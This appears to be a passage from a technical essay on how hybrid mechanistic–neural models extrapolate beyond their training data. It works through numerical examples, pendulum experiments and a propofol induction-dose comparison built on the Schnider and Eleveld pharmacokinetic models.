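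*Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets. Pretrained models did very well on small tables with random splits, but tree-based models and ordinary neural networks did better when the test cases came from new groups, such as unseen hospitals. Tree ensembles give constant predictions outside their training range, so their success suggests that these tests require little extrapolation in the individual covariates. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the new model, released in September, ranks first on the regression tasks of the TabArena benchmark, but TabArena uses random splits, so the ranking isn't evidence about extrapolation.

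### Near the edge and far away

Just outside the training data, a model's error depends mainly on how well it fits the cases near the edge. If the prediction at age 60 is too high by e and its slope is too high by s, the error a short distance r beyond 60 is about e + s·r, plus a small amount for curvature. Training data are often thin near the edge, so the slope may be poorly determined. A few more patients in their late fifties could reduce this error considerably.

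Farther out, the default shape takes over. Suppose clearance rises by one unit a year up to age 65 and then stays level, and two models fit it perfectly up to age 60. The first continues in a straight line, as a ReLU network would, and the second stays at its last value, as a tree would:

| Age | Error of the straight line | Error of the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0 | 3 |
| 70 | 5 | 5 |
| 85 | 20 | 5 |

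The straight line is better for 63-year-olds and much worse for 85-year-olds, although both models had the same training data and the same perfect score. If clearance had kept rising, the straight line would have been right at every age. Adding patients under 60 would not change either column, but a better assumption about the shape, such as a mechanistic equation with a learned correction, might.

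## How hybrid models extrapolate and where their corrections fail

Outside its training data, a hybrid model combines two extrapolations. The mechanistic part still follows its equation, while the network's output levels off, continues in a straight line or drifts towards a constant, as it would in a purely learned model. How much the network's errors affect the prediction depends on where the network appears in the equation.

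### Where the network goes

In the most common design, the network adds a correction, g, to the mechanistic rate of change. For the single-dose drug, the equation is dC/dt = −kC + g(C, x). Because g can take any value, it can violate guarantees of the mechanism, such as that concentration never becomes negative. If k is 0.1 and g stays at −0.02 while the drug disappears, the predicted concentration falls below zero.

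A network can instead set the parameters of the mechanistic model, as in dC/dt = −k(x)·C, where k(x) is the network's output for a patient with covariates x. For any positive k, the concentration falls towards zero without going negative and stays proportional to the dose, so an error in k changes only how fast it falls. Suppose k is 0.08 for 75-year-olds, but a network trained on people aged up to 60 outputs 0.1. After 20 units of time, the predicted concentration is 33% too low. But this design can't correct an equation of the wrong form. If elimination runs at a constant rate at high concentrations, no single k will fit the patient. Hydrologists use the same design when they have an LSTM set the parameters of a river model.

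In the remaining design, the network replaces one process. *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Samadi and Schuppert, 2026) gives the example of a bioreactor, a tank in which cells grow. Fixed equations track mass and the chemical reactions, and a network supplies the cells' growth rate. A wrong growth rate still produces wrong predictions, but those predictions conserve mass.

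Replacing a process with a network can also change the network's inputs. In *Beyond the Training Data* (2025), a network is used for convection in a climate model, and its output is mixed with that of the conventional scheme, with more weight on the network where it is more confident. Once the network ran inside the climate model, its average weight differed from the value implied by the training data, which indicates a considerable shift in its inputs. Because the network's output affects the simulated atmosphere, which provides its next input, a hybrid of this kind can leave its training support even if nothing outside the model has changed.

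### A worked example with two endings

Suppose the true relation is y = 2x + 0.1x², the mechanistic model is 2x, and the training data cover x from 0 to 10. Both the purely learned model and the hybrid fit these data perfectly, and their learned parts stay constant beyond 10. The purely learned model then predicts 30 for every larger x, and the hybrid predicts 2x + 10. The errors are:

| x | True value | Mechanistic | Purely learned | Hybrid |
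|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 38.4 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| 15 | 52.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 40 | 50 | 30 |

The purely learned model has a smaller error than the mechanistic one up to x = 15 and a larger error beyond that point. The hybrid has the smallest error throughout, but its error grows by 30 between x = 10 and x = 20, as much as the mechanistic model's. The hybrid's error stays 10 below the mechanistic model's because the correction it learned at the edge of the data remains constant.

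The hybrid's advantage over the purely learned model depends on how the network extrapolates. Suppose the learned parts continue in straight lines outside the data, as ReLU networks do. The correction 0.1x² has a slope of 2 at x = 10, the edge of the data, so the hybrid predicts 2x + 10 + 2(x − 10), or 4x − 10. The whole relation, 2x + 0.1x², has a slope of 4 there, so the purely learned model predicts 30 + 4(x − 10), which is also 4x − 10. The two models are therefore identical outside the data, with an error of 10 at x = 20. Adding a straight-line mechanism to such a network doesn't improve its extrapolation in this case, but it can still help with noisy data, because the network may estimate the slope at the edge poorly.

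Now change the truth beyond x = 10 only. Instead of continuing to rise, the required correction falls by 3 for each unit of x, so it reaches zero at about 13.3 and then becomes negative. The training data are the same as before, and so are all three models:

| x | True value | Mechanistic | Purely learned | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 15 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

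The hybrid is now the worst of the three at each of these distances, although it still beats the mechanism up to about x = 11.7. A hybrid of this kind beats its own mechanism only where the learned correction has the right sign and is less than twice the size required. At x = 12, the sign is still right, but the hybrid adds 10 when it should add only 4. At x = 15 and x = 20, it adds 10 when it should subtract.

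No amount of training data below 10 could distinguish the two cases. Propofol clearance could produce such a reversal because it rises and then falls with age. A correction that raises clearance with age in younger patients might keep it too high in older ones.

As a precaution, the modeller can fade the correction out as the inputs leave the training support. Samadi and Schuppert list rules of this kind among the standard hybrid designs. If the correction had faded to zero by x = 20, the hybrid's error there would be 40 instead of 30 in the first case and 20 instead of 30 in the second. Fading loses some accuracy if the correction would still have helped outside the training support, but it keeps the error no larger than the mechanism's.

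### Why training can leave the mechanism unused

The worked example assumed that the mechanism kept its slope of 2 and the network learned only the remainder. Training doesn't produce this division automatically. If the modeller fits both parts together, the training error depends only on their sum. A flexible network can compensate for almost any value of the mechanism's parameters, so minimising the training error does little to make those parameters correct.

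Takeishi and Kalousis (2021), in *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling*, measured the effect on a simulated pendulum with friction and an external force. Their hybrid had to reconstruct the pendulum's path and estimate its natural frequency, which was typically about 2. With plain joint training, the average error was 0.370 for the path and 1.04 for the frequency. Adding penalties that kept the full model close to its mechanistic part and tied the frequency estimate to simulated examples reduced the frequency error to 0.229 but left the path error almost unchanged at 0.363. Reconstruction error alone would therefore have shown little difference between the two models.

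The difference matters outside the training data. In the drug model with k set to 0.05 instead of 0.1, a correction of −0.05C supplies the other half of the elimination. If the correction levels off above the highest training concentration of 0.5, the elimination rate at a concentration of 10 is 0.525 instead of 1. *Error Estimates and Convergence Analysis for Learning Mechanism--AI Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026) distinguishes reaching the lowest possible loss from recovering the true dynamics, which also requires observations that can distinguish the candidate models.

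A widely used remedy is APHYNITY, which Yin and colleagues introduced in 2021. It searches for the smallest correction that still lets the model fit the data, so for the drug it would favor k = 0.1 with no correction. But the smallest correction can still leave the mechanism with the wrong parameters. In the worked example, if training could also adjust the mechanism's slope, minimizing the correction's mean square on 0 to 10 would give a slope of 2.75 instead of 2. With the correction held constant beyond 10, the hybrid would then predict 57.5 at x = 20. This is closer to the true value than the prediction with a slope of 2 if the true value is 80, but further from it if the true value is 20.

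*Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu, 2026) reports a failure of this kind in real data on concrete strength, which rises roughly with the logarithm of the concrete's age. An APHYNITY hybrid with the logarithm built in did better than an ordinary network on cases like the training data, but only about as well under a shift in age, and its average response to age no longer looked logarithmic. A different hybrid, which estimates the logarithmic term first and then trains a network once on what is left, did much better under the shift.

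Fitting in stages doesn't help if the model combines its parts in the wrong way. Both of these hybrids add the network's output to the mechanism's. In a simulated problem where the known term multiplies an unknown one, they were only slightly better than an ordinary network, even without a shift.

Richter and Kilbertus (2026), in *OrthoReg*, study hybrids whose mechanism is itself selected from a library of candidate terms. The selection method shrinks the coefficients of those terms, and the network can relearn the part that the shrinking removed, even if a penalty keeps the network small. Their remedy penalises the overlap between the network's output and each library term:

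penalty = λ·Σⱼ ⟨g, φⱼ⟩²,

where φⱼ is a library term and the brackets denote the average product of the two functions over the training states. On a pendulum with three forces missing from the library, this cut the error in the predicted rate of change more than 100-fold in one shifted group, compared with a hybrid that penalised only the network's size. However, the error in the predicted path on familiar cases rose about twelvefold. In another shifted group the path error barely moved, from 1.07 to 1.01, on a scale where predicting zero at every moment would score 1. A better rate of change in one group therefore didn't guarantee a usable path in another.

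### Four parts and a fixed order of training

Meir and colleagues split the rate of change in two ways, into mechanistic and learned parts and into parts with and without the intervention. If X is the state of the system and u(t) the intervention, such as an infusion rate or a torque (a twisting force), their model is

dX/dt = m₀(X) + g₀(X) + [m₁(X) + g₁(X)]·u(t).

Here m₀ and m₁ come from theory, and the networks g₀ and g₁ correct them separately, g₀ correcting m₀ and g₁ correcting m₁. All four may also depend on time and on the parameters of the patient or object. For a pendulum, m₀ includes the pull of gravity and m₁ includes the effect of each unit of torque.

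This form assumes that, in a given state, doubling the intervention doubles its effect. Because g₀ and g₁ don't take the intervention as an input, a new dose or torque doesn't by itself put them outside their training support. A further assumption is that the whole schedule of interventions is fixed in advance, which isn't true when an anaesthetist adjusts the infusion as the patient responds.

The training has three steps:

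1. Obtain the parameters of the mechanism. For propofol, published formulas give them from the patient's covariates. For the pendulum, Meir and colleagues simulate paths from the mechanistic model with known parameters, train an encoder (a network that estimates the parameters from a path), and apply it to the observed paths.
2. Freeze the mechanism, along with the encoder if there is one.
3. Train only the corrections, starting from small weights, so that the first predictions stay close to the mechanism's.

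Freezing the mechanism's parameters prevents them from drifting while the networks take over their role. But if the frozen values are wrong, the corrections have to compensate, and they may fail to do so outside the training data. Meir and colleagues describe the inferred values as effective parameters, which give the mechanism a useful starting point but don't estimate the true ones.

Meir and colleagues trained the networks on short windows cut from longer records, which created an extrapolation problem. The drug concentration is zero before a treatment and doesn't return to zero within the record, so randomly chosen windows almost never start at zero. The model would then be effectively outside its training range at the start of every treatment. For propofol, they therefore made at least 15% of each training batch start at time zero. Another 15% included an active infusion, because g₁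 can't be trained on moments when u is zero.

### The pendulum test

In the pendulum simulation of Meir and colleagues, the true pendulum is a solid cylinder swinging from one end, but the mechanistic model treats it as a point mass on a weightless rod. They simulated 5,000 cylinders for 10 seconds each, with a constant torque of 10, 10.5, 11, 11.5 or 12. The shifted test used torques of 12.5, 13 and 13.5. They compared the mechanistic model, a neural ODE and the hybrid on 50,000 test paths and repeated the experiment 20 times.

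The mechanistic model had the largest error. On the training torques, the hybrid was slightly more accurate than the neural ODE. All three models did worse on the higher torques, but the hybrid lost less accuracy than the neural ODE and had the smallest error.

A second test changed the torque partway through. Each of 5,000 new cylinders swung for 10 seconds under a torque of 10, and the encoder estimated the parameters from this motion. The models then predicted the next 10 seconds under torques of 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. At 10 and 11, within the training range, the neural ODE and the hybrid were again comparable. As the torque moved farther below that range, the hybrid kept its accuracy better than the neural ODE. The hybrid's advantage therefore appeared both above and below the training torques and became clearer with distance from them.

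These results support the hybrid as a whole, but they don't show that the pendulum equation is responsible. By a rough calculation, a mid-range cylinder that starts at rest at −0.2 radians reaches a largest angle of about 0.51 radians at a torque of 12 and 0.55 at 13.5. The states are nearly the same in both groups, so the main difference is the torque. The neural ODE takes torque as an input and has to extrapolate in it. The hybrid's correction networks don't take torque as an input, and the hybrid assumes that the effect of torque is proportional, which is exactly true here. The comparison didn't include a purely learned model with the same proportional form, which would show how much of the advantage comes from that assumption alone.

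The simplified pendulum is also less deficient than it looks. Both pendulums obey an equation of the form

angular acceleration = −A·sin θ + B·torque,

where θ is the angle and only the constants A and B differ. A cylinder of 3.75 kg, 4.25 metres long and 2.25 metres in radius moves exactly like a point of about 2.3 kg at a distance of 3.4 metres. With those values, the mechanistic model would make no error at all, so its poor result must come from the encoder's estimates. The corrections only had to repair wrong constants. A true pendulum with air resistance, which the simplified equation lacks, would be a harder test.

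### When the mechanism's own parameters shift

In the pendulum test the torque changed, but the masses and lengths came from the same ranges as in training. Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation*, argue that ordinary hybrid training fails when the parameters shift. Their models also use an encoder, which estimates the parameters from an observed stretch of a path. The equation and its correction then predict the rest. The equation may hold for any parameter value, but the encoder is purely learned, so it can return the wrong frequency for a pendulum slower than any in training. Even a perfect equation will then predict the wrong path.

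In one experiment, hybrids trained on damped pendulums with frequencies between 1.5 and 3.1 were tested on pendulums with frequencies between 0.5 and 1.5. The squared error of one hybrid, APHYNITY, was about 6 times as high on these slower pendulums as on held-out pendulums from the training range. In similar tests, the ratio was about 45 for an electrical circuit and 49 for two substances that react and diffuse.

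Their remedy, expert augmentation, uses the hybrid to generate its own training data:

1. Train the hybrid in the usual way, then freeze the equation and its correction.
2. Choose a wider range of mechanistic parameters that includes the expected test cases, such as frequencies from 0.5 to 3.5.
3. Draw parameters from this range and simulate paths with the frozen model.
4. Continue training the encoder on the real and simulated paths together, using the known parameters of the simulated ones.

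This reduced APHYNITY's error on the shifted cases about 11-fold for the pendulum and 49-fold for the reacting substances, but only 1.6-fold for the circuit. A second hybrid, based on the method of Takeishi and Kalousis, showed no improvement for the circuit. Wehenkel and colleagues suggest that the circuit's parameters are hard to identify from its behaviour, so the frozen model was inaccurate.

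The method assumes that the frozen correction is exact across the wider range, which Wehenkel and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee because the correction comes from the original training data alone. If the correction has the wrong sign there, the encoder learns from wrong paths. They also assume that effects missing from the mechanism, such as friction, are distributed as in training. Augmentation still helped when they shifted friction moderately, but its benefit declined with larger shifts. The mechanism must have few enough parameters to sample densely, and an expert has to choose the range. A range that is too narrow will miss some test cases, and one that is too wide may reduce accuracy on familiar cases.

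Wehenkel and colleagues also tested augmented APHYNITY on 21 video recordings of a real double pendulum, an arm hanging from another arm. They trained the models on the last 16 seconds of each recording, when friction had slowed the arms, and tested them on the first 12 seconds. Augmented APHYNITY did better than the frictionless equation, a neural ODE and ordinary APHYNITY. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only three training runs, and the researchers chose the range of speeds to simulate after looking at the speeds in all the data, including the test data, which nobody would have in a new application.

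Meir and colleagues also train their encoder on simulated paths, but they generate these from the mechanism alone, before any correction exists, so the encoder doesn't depend on the correction being right. But the simulated paths lack whatever the mechanism leaves out, so the real paths may differ from the encoder's training paths from the start.

### Accurate inside, wrong outside

Samadi and Schuppert tested a hybrid model whose prior knowledge is a structure instead of an equation. Its 16 yes-or-no inputs form four known groups of four. A learned table turns each group into a yes or no, and a final table with 16 rows turns the four results into a prediction. They left 1, 2, 4 or 6 of those 16 rows out of training. Average accuracy stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 on the remaining rows, but on the missing rows it was 0.35, 0.35, 0.56 and 0.49 respectively, about as good as guessing.

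The averages are uncertain, since they cover only 10 runs and a run with one missing row tends to get nearly all of those cases right or nearly all wrong. The explanation is still clear, because the grouping specifies which inputs belong together but not what a missing row should predict, whereas an equation such as −kC gives a prediction for every new concentration. How much prior knowledge helps outside the training support therefore depends on what it determines there, and a structure that greatly improves learning inside the support may determine nothing beyond it. Users of Samadi and Schuppert's model can at least count the rows without training cases before applying it to a new case, which gives them a warning that in-distribution accuracy can't.

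Richter and Kilbertus found that models can lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar data even when they include mechanistic equations. They trained models on an oscillator that can settle at either of two resting points, using only paths around one of them. On the same scale as before, where predicting zero scores 1, the error of their hybrid with the overlap penalty rose from 0.56 near the familiar point to 4.93 near the other. The error of the hybrid that penalised only the size of the correction rose from 0.54 to 7.46. The overlap penalty made the increase smaller and far more consistent between runs, but neither model was usable around the second resting point.

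### When a hybrid is not worth building

Meir and colleagues recommend hybrids when the mechanism is relevant but incomplete. If the mechanism is so poor that the correction must supply most of the prediction, a purely learned model may do better because it doesn't start from a wrong assumption. If the mechanism is already accurate, the correction may mostly add noise. For example, if the mechanism has a constant error of 2%, and a correction removes this error on average but varies between training sets with a standard deviation of 3%, the root mean squared error rises from 2% to 3%. Richter and Kilbertus saw a similar pattern. Their method helped most when the library missed part of the dynamics, less when little was missing, and only modestly when most was missing.

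Relying too heavily on an imperfect mechanism can also do harm. *Modeling Batch Crystallization under Uncertainty Using Physics-informed Machine Learning* (2026) trained networks with a penalty for departing from physical equations that were deliberately somewhat wrong. A moderate penalty helped, but a very strong one made the predictions worse. With 10 or fewer training runs, all the models had similar errors, so adding physics didn't make up for the shortage of data.

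A hybrid is also harder to justify if people will use it only on cases like the training data. In the propofol test, the purely learned model was the most accurate on familiar patients. Hybrids also take longer to train. In *From Grey-Box to Green-Box* (2026), which concerns the monitoring of structures such as bridges, a hybrid that could extrapolate was more accurate than a purely learned model at every amount of training data, but its extra training time grew with the amount of data.

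A modeller can test a correction near the edge of the available data before relying on it, for example by training on patients aged up to 50 and comparing the hybrid with its mechanism alone on those between 50 and 60. If the correction doesn't help there, it is hard to justify using it at 75. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because the correction may still fail further out. In the worked example, a hybrid trained up to x = 8 would have an error of 3.6 at x = 10, compared with 10 for the mechanism, and it would pass under both versions of the truth because they differ only beyond 10.

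## The propofol dosing test with three groups of patients

Meir and colleagues also used their hybrid model to choose an induction dose of propofol, the first dose, which makes the patient unconscious. They compared it with a mechanistic model and a neural ODE on patients like those in the training data, on patients who were either older or obese, and on patients who were both. The ranking of the three models changed from group to group.

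### Real patients and simulated drug levels

The 12,155 patients came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. The researchers took each patient's age, sex, weight and height, and noted whether the patient had received an opioid beforehand. They simulated the doses and drug concentrations.

The simulation divides the body into three compartments. A₁ is the amount of drug in the blood and the organs with a rich blood supply, A₂ the amount in muscle, A₃ the amount in fat, and u(t) the infusion rate:

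dA₁/dt = −(k₁₀ + k₁₂ + k₁₃)·A₁ + k₂₁A₂ + k₃₁A₃ + u(t)

dA₂/dt = k₁₂A₁ − k₂₁A₂

dA₃/dt = k₁₃A₁ − k₃₁A₃

The constant k₁₀ is the rate of elimination, and the other constants are the rates at which the drug moves between compartments. Dividing A₁ by the volume V₁ gives the concentration in the blood plasma, Cp. The brain responds with a delay, so a fourth equation describes the concentration at the drug's site of action, the effect site:

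dCe/dt = kₑ₀·(Cp − Ce).

The larger kₑ₀ is, the faster the effect site follows the blood.

The oracle model and the mechanistic model both use these four equations, with different formulas for the constants. The oracle is the model from *Pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic model for propofol for broad application in anaesthesia and sedation* (Eleveld, Colin and colleagues, 2018), which was fitted to 15,433 measured concentrations from 30 earlier studies. The mechanistic model is the Schnider model of 1998. *Pharmacokinetic models for propofol* (Absalom, Mani and colleagues, 2009) describes its parameters in detail.

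| | Schnider (mechanism) | Eleveld (oracle) |
|---|---|---|
| People behind the model | 24 healthy volunteers aged 26 to 81 | 1,033 people, from premature infants to age 88 |
| Central volume V₁ | 4.27 litres for everyone | 6.28 litres at 70 kg, larger in heavier people |
| Clearance | linear in weight, height and lean body mass | proportional to weight^0.75; higher in women, lower with opioids |
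| kₑ₀ | 0.456 per minute | 0.146 per minute at 70 kg |

### From a concentration to a dose

Older people need a lower concentration of propofol, so Meir and colleagues set the target at the effect site, in micrograms per millilitre, to

Ce* = 4 − 0.04·(age − 18).

This gives 3.12 at age 40 and 1.72 at age 75. The simulated anaesthetist injects 30 mg every 10 seconds until the full dose is given. Patients under 55 can receive 1.5 to 2.5 mg/kg, and patients aged 55 or over 1.0 to 1.5 mg/kg, in steps of 0.1 mg/kg. These ranges resemble the official guidelines. Sahinovic, Struys and Absalom (2018), in *Clinical Pharmacokinetics and Pharmacodynamics of Propofol*, quote a recommended induction dose of 2 to 2.5 mg/kg for healthy adults under 55.

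For each test patient, a model simulates 210 seconds for every dose on the menu. It excludes doses for which the plasma concentration reaches 25 micrograms per millilitre, then selects the dose whose peak effect-site concentration is closest to the target. The correct dose is the one the oracle selects by the same procedure, and the score is the absolute percentage error of the model's dose.

The hybrid adds two pairs of neural networks to Schnider's equations. One pair corrects the first compartment, which the drug enters directly and through which it reaches the other two. The other pair corrects the effect site, where one network multiplies the rate of change and can therefore lengthen or shorten the delay. The neural ODE learns the rates of change of Cp and Ce without any of these equations. Both models learned from 40-second windows, with a loss function that divides errors in Ce by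 3.5 and errors in Cp by 25 before squaring them. An error in Ce therefore counts about 51 times as much as an equal error in Cp, which makes sense because the choice of dose depends mainly on Ce.

### The ranking in each group

The models ranked as follows, from the smallest average dose error to the largest:

| Group | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | purely learned | hybrid | mechanistic |
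| OOD (over 60 or BMI above 30) | hybrid | purely learned | mechanistic |
| Extreme OOD (over 60 and BMI above 30) | hybrid | mechanistic | purely learned |

The purely learned model went from best of the three to worst as the patients became less like those in training. A tester who had only the in-distribution scores would have chosen it, even though it was the worst model for obese people over 60.

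The published equations suggest one reason why the hybrid's corrections could carry over to heavier patients. To match the oracle's central volume, the hybrid has to treat each injected milligram as about 0.77 mg in a 50 kg patient, 0.63 mg at 90 kg and 0.59 mg at 120 kg. Using the 90 kg correction at 120 kg would give an error of only about 7%. To match the delay, kₑ₀ has to be between 0.35 and 0.28 times Schnider's value over the same weight range. These corrections are large but change slowly with weight, so a network whose output levels off outside its training data would still be nearly right. The neural ODE, by contrast, has to extrapolate the whole response to the drug.

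### Lean body mass in the Schnider model

The Schnider model has a well-known weakness in obese patients. It calculates clearance, in litres per minute, as

CL = 1.89 + 0.0456·(W − 77) − 0.0681·(LBM − 59) + 0.0264·(H − 177),

where W is weight in kilograms, H is height in centimetres and LBM is lean body mass. Lean body mass comes from the James equation:

- men: LBM = 1.1·W − 128·(W/H)²
- women: LBM = 1.07·W − 148·(W/H)²

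The subtracted term grows with the square of weight, so at a given height the result rises with weight to a peak and then falls. An equation of the form aW − b(W/H)² peaks where a = 2bW/H². With height in centimetres, W/H² is the BMI divided by 10,000, so the peak is at a BMI of 5,000·a/b. This is 36.1 for women and 43.0 for men, close to the values of about 37 and 42 that Absalom and colleagues give. At twice the peak BMI, the equation gives a lean body mass of zero.

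The table shows the effect for a woman 165 cm tall who has received no opioid. The fat-free mass comes from a newer formula, on which the Eleveld model's version is based.

| Weight (BMI) | Lean mass, James | Fat-free mass, newer formula | Clearance, Schnider | Clearance, Eleveld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 kg (22.0) | 44.6 kg | 39.3 kg | 1.78 | 1.87 |
| 80 kg (29.4) | 50.8 kg | 46.5 kg | 2.27 | 2.32 |
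| 100 kg (36.7) | 52.6 kg | 52.2 kg | 3.06 | 2.74 |
| 120 kg (44.1) | 50.1 kg | 56.9 kg | 4.14 | 3.15 |
| 140 kg (51.4) | 43.3 kg | 60.9 kg | 5.52 | 3.53 |

The two clearances differ by about 5% or less up to a BMI of about 29, but at 140 kg Schnider's is 56% higher because its equation has a minus sign in front of LBM. Between 60 and 80 kg, the extra weight adds 0.91 to Schnider's clearance and the rise in LBM subtracts 0.42. Between 120 and 140 kg, the extra weight again adds 0.91, but LBM falls, which adds another 0.47.

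According to *General Purpose Pharmacokinetic-Pharmacodynamic Models for Target-Controlled Infusion of Anaesthetic Drugs*, the developers didn't notice the problem because nobody in their data had a BMI above 32. The mechanistic model therefore has a training range too, and many obese patients in the test lie outside it. Absalom and colleagues describe safeguards that makers of infusion pumps have added. One pump holds lean mass at its peak value, and another does not accept weights beyond the peak. For the 140 kg woman, holding lean mass at its peak would lower the clearance from 5.52 to 4.88, which closes only about a third of the gap to Eleveld's value. The rest of the gap comes mainly from the assumption that clearance rises linearly with weight.

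The Eleveld model avoids both problems. Its clearance for a woman who has received no opioid is 2.10·(W/70)^0.75, so doubling the weight raises clearance by only 68%. It uses fat-free mass only for the volume of the third compartment, and for women the newer formula is

FFM = 9,270·W / (8,780 + 244·BMI).

Weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the result rises towards a ceiling as weight increases and never falls. The Eleveld model's version adds an age adjustment that matters mainly in children.

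### Volume and delay matter more for the first dose

The James equation can't be the main reason for the mechanistic model's errors in this test. Absalom and colleagues explain that the Schnider model uses weight, height and lean mass only to estimate how fast the body eliminates the drug, which mostly affects the later infusion that keeps a patient asleep. Meir and colleagues tested only the first dose and followed it for three and a half minutes. For a 75-year-old woman of 165 cm and 120 kg, replacing Schnider's clearance with Eleveld's would raise the predicted peak at the effect site by only about 13%. The James equation's error would also lead to an overdose, because a clearance that is too high makes the predicted concentration too low, whereas the Schnider model as a whole chooses doses that are too small by the oracle's standard.

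The small doses come from the other two differences between the models. Schnider's central volume is smaller, so the same injection produces a higher plasma concentration. Its kₑ₀ is about three times as large, so the effect-site concentration approaches the plasma concentration while the latter is still high. The next table gives the dose required to reach the target under each model, calculated from the published equations for a single injection without opioids.

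| Patient | Target | Dose needed, Eleveld | Dose needed, Schnider | Lowest dose on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 40, 70 kg, 170 cm | 3.12 | 2.0 mg/kg | 0.8 mg/kg | 1.5 mg/kg |
| Woman of 68, 65 kg, 157 cm | 2.00 | 1.3 mg/kg | 0.5 mg/kg | 1.0 mg/kg |
| Woman of 75, 100 kg, 165 cm | 1.72 | 1.0 mg/kg | 0.3 mg/kg | 1.0 mg/kg |

An example from Absalom and colleagues is consistent with this. For a target of 4 in a 70 kg patient, a pump using the Schnider model starts with 77 mg, or 1.1 mg/kg. That is well below the minimum of 1.5 mg/kg for patients under 55 in the test, even though almost all of those patients have lower targets.

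If Meir and colleagues used Schnider's published kₑ₀, their mechanistic model would choose the lowest available dose for nearly every patient. Its dose error would then be about 25% for the 40-year-old, 23% for the 68-year-old and zero for the obese 75-year-old, who is farthest from the training patients. The model may therefore move from last place to second in the extreme group mainly because the lowest dose is the right one for many older, obese patients, rather than because its physiology is sound.

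The hybrid might benefit in the same way, because Schnider's equations lower its doses where its corrections are too weak, and low doses are often right in this group. One could check this by adding a rule that always picks the lowest dose and seeing how it ranks in each group.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the mechanistic Schnider model. Each model's developers had to estimate the effect-site concentration from brain activity, and they used different measures and methods. *General Purpose Pharmacokinetic-Pharmacodynamic Models* warns that such differences can make effect-site concentrations from different models hard to compare. A target of 3.12 on Eleveld's scale may correspond to a different number on Schnider's. If so, part of the Schnider model's error is a mismatch between scales, which affects familiar and unfamiliar patients alike and isn't a failure to extrapolate.

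### The target and the limits of the menu

How often the lowest dose is right depends on the target, which the paper reports inconsistently. The formula gives a target of 2.0 for a 68-year-old, but an example in the appendix shows a 68-year-old woman with a target of 2.50. A slope of 0.03 per year instead of 0.04 would give 2.50. The best dose in the example, 1.3 mg/kg, doesn't show which target was used, because by the Eleveld equations it fits 2.0 if she had received no opioid and 2.5 if she had.

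With the smaller slope, the obese 75-year-old in the extreme group would have a target of 2.29 and need about 1.3 mg/kg, and a model that always picked the lowest dose would be wrong by 23% instead of exactly right. The Eleveld model's estimate of the concentration needed for half the maximum effect falls from 3.4 at age 20 to 2.3 at age 80, a smaller drop than the formula's, which is from 3.92 to 1.52.

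The limits that the menu sets on the dose error also differ by age:

| | Largest possible overdose | Largest possible underdose |
|---|---|---|
| Under 55 | 67% (2.5 instead of 1.5) | 40% (1.5 instead of 2.5) |
| 55 or over | 50% (1.5 instead of 1.0) | 33% (1.0 instead of 1.5) |

Everyone in the extreme group is over 60, so no dose error there can exceed 50%. Among patients under 55, the error can exceed 50% only for those whose right dose is 1.5 or 1.6 mg/kg. For the 40-year-old man, who needs 2.0 mg/kg, it can't exceed 25%. Once a model picks the highest or lowest dose on the menu, its dose error stops growing, even if its predicted concentrations become much worse. A one-step mistake is also a larger percentage error in older patients, because 0.1 mg/kg is 10% of a 1.0 mg/kg dose but only 4% of a 2.5 mg/kg dose.

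This makes it hard to interpret how each model's error grows across the groups. Comparing models within one group is safer, because they all choose from the same menu for the same patients. Even then, a very inaccurate model can do well when the right dose is at the end of the menu. Giving every patient the same wide menu, say from 0.3 to 3 mg/kg, would remove most of the problem, as would reporting the error in the predicted concentration alongside the error in the dose.

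### What the hybrid won in the overlapping groups

Because the OOD group includes the extreme one, the hybrid's two wins are not independent. Suppose the extreme patients make up 30% of the OOD group and the average errors are:

| | Purely learned | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one limit exceeded | 9% | 10% |
| Both limits exceeded | 20% | 12% |
| OOD group as defined | 12.3% | 10.6% |

In this invented case, the hybrid model ranks first in both published comparisons, but the purely learned model is better for patients who are only old or only obese. The reported ranking is consistent with this case. It does imply that the mechanistic model is worse than the purely learned one for patients who exceed only one limit, because it is worse in the whole OOD group despite being better in the extreme part.

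The main text describes averaging over the patients in each group, so the score seems more likely to be a mean than a median. If it is a mean, the purely learned model could have come last in the extreme group because of large errors in a minority of patients. If it is a median, the typical patient in that group got a worse dose from the purely learned model than from the other two models.

### Advantages that came with the equations

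The hybrid drew on data from people over 60 through the Schnider model, whose formulas reflect how the body changes with age. For example, the volume of Schnider's second compartment falls from 18.9 litres at age 53 to 10.3 litres at 75. The oracle has a similar trend, from 19.3 to 13.7 litres in a 70 kg patient. The hybrid contains this trend from the start, while the neural ODE has to extrapolate it from people aged 60 or younger. Some of the hybrid's advantage for age may therefore come from older people's data rather than the form of the equations. The evidence that the equations help is stronger for obesity, because none of the 24 volunteers had a BMI above 32.

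The neural ODE was also at a disadvantage because it tracks only the plasma and effect-site concentrations, while the hybrid also tracks the drug in muscle and fat. Some of that drug flows back into the blood. According to the Eleveld equations, three minutes after an injection into the 68-year-old woman from the earlier table, the return flow from muscle is about a sixth of the flow out of the central compartment. Two patients can have the same plasma and effect-site concentrations but different amounts of drug in their muscles, in which case their concentrations will change at different rates.

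The neural ODE can partly make up for this because it also receives the time and the patient's covariates. For patients like those in the training data, these may indicate quite well how much drug has reached the muscles, which would be consistent with the neural ODE ranking first in-distribution. They may be less informative for an obese patient who receives more injections over a longer period. Testing a neural ODE with four state variables and no built-in equations would show how much of the hybrid's advantage comes from tracking the extra compartments.

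### How far the oracle resembles a patient

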